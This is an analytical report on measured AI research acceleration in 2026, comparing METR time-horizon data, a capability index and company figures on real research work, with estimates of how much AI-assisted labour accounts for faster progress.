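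In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that the scores also fit a one-time jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, but did not fit a jump alone. The same mix of a jump and a change in growth rate makes o3 hard to interpret, and in both cases there are few models to go on.

METR's horizons show less of this second acceleration than AECI does. If the doubling time had fallen from four months to two, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours would have grown to about 340 hours in a year. Even the 1.4-fold increase in pace for all developers implies nearly 100 hours, but METR measured 27. Harder tasks in TH2 may explain part of the difference, and AECI covers some models that Anthropic has not released. A given gain on the index may also lengthen horizons less than it used to. The horizon data by themselves support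 a continued fast pace better than a doubled one.

METR guessed that AI-assisted research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI would have to increase research labour to double the pace of progress. If better algorithms and more training compute each supplied half of past progress, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast. In a simple model where algorithmic progress grows with the square root of research labour and of computing power for experiments, tripling it through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raised this to roughly ten times to allow for good ideas becoming harder to find, which is close to the twelvefold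 speed-up that Anthropic staff reported informally.

Outsiders can't check the central judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted at least part of the support for that finding.

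Help from AI could therefore be hiding a loss of the gains that began in 2024, but METR's estimates allow a rough check. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure. Dividing a twofold acceleration by this factor leaves about 1.15, so without AI's help Anthropic would still have been advancing slightly faster than in 2024 and 2025, and the earlier boost would not have faded. But if the acceleration was 1.3-fold and AI's contribution was still 1.7-fold, progress without AI had dropped to about three quarters of the earlier rate. METR's range includes both cases. Even in the first case, reasoning training might not be the reason, since larger computing budgets could also have kept the pace up.

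### Judgment and real work

For its November update, METR also tested models on work that a program can't score. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings aren't in units of time, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time to compare with the one for checkable tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

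OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' work are easier to compare with METR's. In November it reported that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*). They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. On METR's typical success curve, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 87% of three-hour tasks.

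The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, combined OpenAI's data with similar figures that Google published for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam compared the 80% horizons on this internal work with those that METR's trend would imply for models with the same capability score. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. When Naam used the best model of early September for the comparison, the ratios were 133 and 177.

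The two larger ratios depend heavily on extrapolation. They assume an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. But METR measured horizons as long as 27 hours only at 50% success, and its 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter. That suggests an 80% horizon of about five to seven hours on METR's tasks, which is 20 to 45 times the real-work figures. This gap is still very large, and it is close to Naam's two smaller ratios.

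Naam's post discusses three replies from critics. The first is that the capability index may be the wrong way to estimate horizons, which does weaken the larger ratios. The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, but that can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare models of matched capability. The third is that some real tasks may be impossible, which could greatly shorten the measured 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks were impossible as given, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's typical curve, that would make the measured 80% horizon a fifth as long. If 20% were impossible, the agent couldn't reach 80% at any task length.

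Scoring also differs. METR's programs check whether the result works, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. OpenAI's accounts also show that much depends on how someone sets the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described a system that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI warned in the same post that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as its measures of agent use.

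The gap between test tasks and real work doesn't settle whether horizons kept growing at the faster rate, because a constant gap leaves the doubling time unchanged. METR's trials with software developers suggest that newer models have helped with real work. Early-2025 tools slowed experienced developers down, and METR reported in early 2026 that more recent tools speed them up. It could no longer measure the size of the speedup because some developers refused to do certain work without AI and others ran several agents at once.

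Naam claims that OpenAI's horizon on real work rose far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If that continued, it would be serious evidence that the speed-up is confined to tasks with checkable answers, but so far it covers only four months at one company. In four months, a horizon doubles at the faster rate and grows 1.5-fold at the old one. A change in the mix of tasks researchers give their agents could easily hide that difference.
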